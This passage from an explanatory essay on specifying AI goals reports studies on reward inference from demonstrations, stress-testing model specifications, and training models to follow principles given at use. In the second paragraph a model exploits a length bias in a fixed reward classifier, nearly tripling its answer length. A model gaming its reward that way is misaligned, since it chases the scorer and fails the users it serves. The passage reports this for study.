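With this many examples, PARED worked best when added to ordinary imitation. With only 500, it beat fine-tuning even when used alone, by 64.6 to 57.9 per cent. The most relevant comparison is with the reward for helpfulness and harmlessness, a written goal that gave the two scores equal weight. PARED instead inferred from the demonstrations how much each feature should count. After fine-tuning, the inferred goal did better with Qwen. With Gemma 3-4B, the written goal did better, by 75.9 to 61.8 per cent, so neither approach is reliably better.

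Being able to read the reward was useful in one test, where the researchers fitted the classifier once and left it unchanged. Its weights showed that it gave credit for length. The model exploited this, and its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the expert answers averaged 532. It scored higher than the experts on a measure of resemblance to the experts, but a judge preferred it to the original model only 58.1 per cent of the time. When the program kept refitting the classifier, answers stayed at about 648 tokens.

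PARED had wrongly treated length as part of the goal, as the helper might treat the newspaper. A person could see this mistake by looking at the weights. But the classifier, like the robot with its list of goals, can only find goals that its features describe.

### Where written principles run out

Because explanations and specifications have such a large effect in these experiments, their clarity matters. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where written principles don't settle what a model should do. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. In one request, someone about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will "definitely" halve costs, with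 no caveats.

The researchers put more than 300,000 such requests to 12 models from four companies and measured how strongly each answer favoured either value. On over 70,000 requests, most of the models diverged substantially. Models from different companies may disagree because their makers want different things, so Zhang and colleagues also looked at five models that OpenAI had trained to follow a single published specification.

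Three other models judged whether the answers complied with the principles. All five answers failed on 0.7 per cent of requests where the five answering models largely agreed, and on 9.7 per cent of those where they disagreed most. A wide range of answers should include at least one acceptable one, so when every answer fails, the principles themselves may conflict.

The researchers found such conflicts in the specification, which told models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid giving dangerous help. For some requests that could come from a legitimate researcher, a model breaks one of these principles whether it answers or refuses. Elsewhere the wording was vague. When asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another the market, and it was unclear what the specification's "objective point of view" would have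 been.

The judges disagreed about the specification too. Each pair gave the same verdict 68 to 77 per cent of the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three scored 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one that contained no false statements. One judge approved, but another thought leaving out established science broke the rule about accuracy.

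These figures show that even long, careful instructions have the borderline cases that Hart described. They don't measure how often principles fail in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to cause conflict. Some gaps also concern the quality of compliant answers. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, and the judges rated all the answers as compliant, but only some of the models suggested safer ways to protect oneself. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding examples to a specification wherever judges disagree, which would use demonstrations to clarify what the wording leaves unclear.

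A clinic or a school may also need principles of its own, which the developer never saw during training. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models to follow whatever principles they are given at the time of use. For each training request, the model received a random selection from 125 principles, such as presenting information in an age-appropriate way. It learned to write a draft, criticise it against the principles, and revise it if necessary. Training began with worked examples of this process, most of them written by a larger model, and then rewarded successful revisions.

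The researchers tested the models on principles that were not in their training data. A judge preferred the trained models' answers between 82.5 and 94.7 per cent of the time over those of the same models before training, which had received the principles as an ordinary instruction. The trained models also won at least 66.8 per cent of comparisons with untrained models given step-by-step directions for criticising and revising their drafts. They usually won in medicine and finance too, which the training hadn't covered, though one result was too close to call.

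Training on demonstrations of how to follow instructions can make a model better at following instructions in general. Another model made most of the judgements about which answer better fitted the principles, but 162 people checked a sample. They preferred the trained model's answers in 85.3 per cent of cases, compared with 91.3 per cent for the judging model. Depending on the test, one person agreed with the majority of the others 52 to 73 per cent of the time.

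The method has no explicit way to tell a model which principle matters most. A school might ask for answers that are friendly, honest and suitable for children, and a ten-year-old might then ask whether a sick pet is going to die. The model can criticise its draft against each principle in turn, but the list doesn't specify how much honesty the school would give up for kindness, and the school may not know until a teacher reads the answer.
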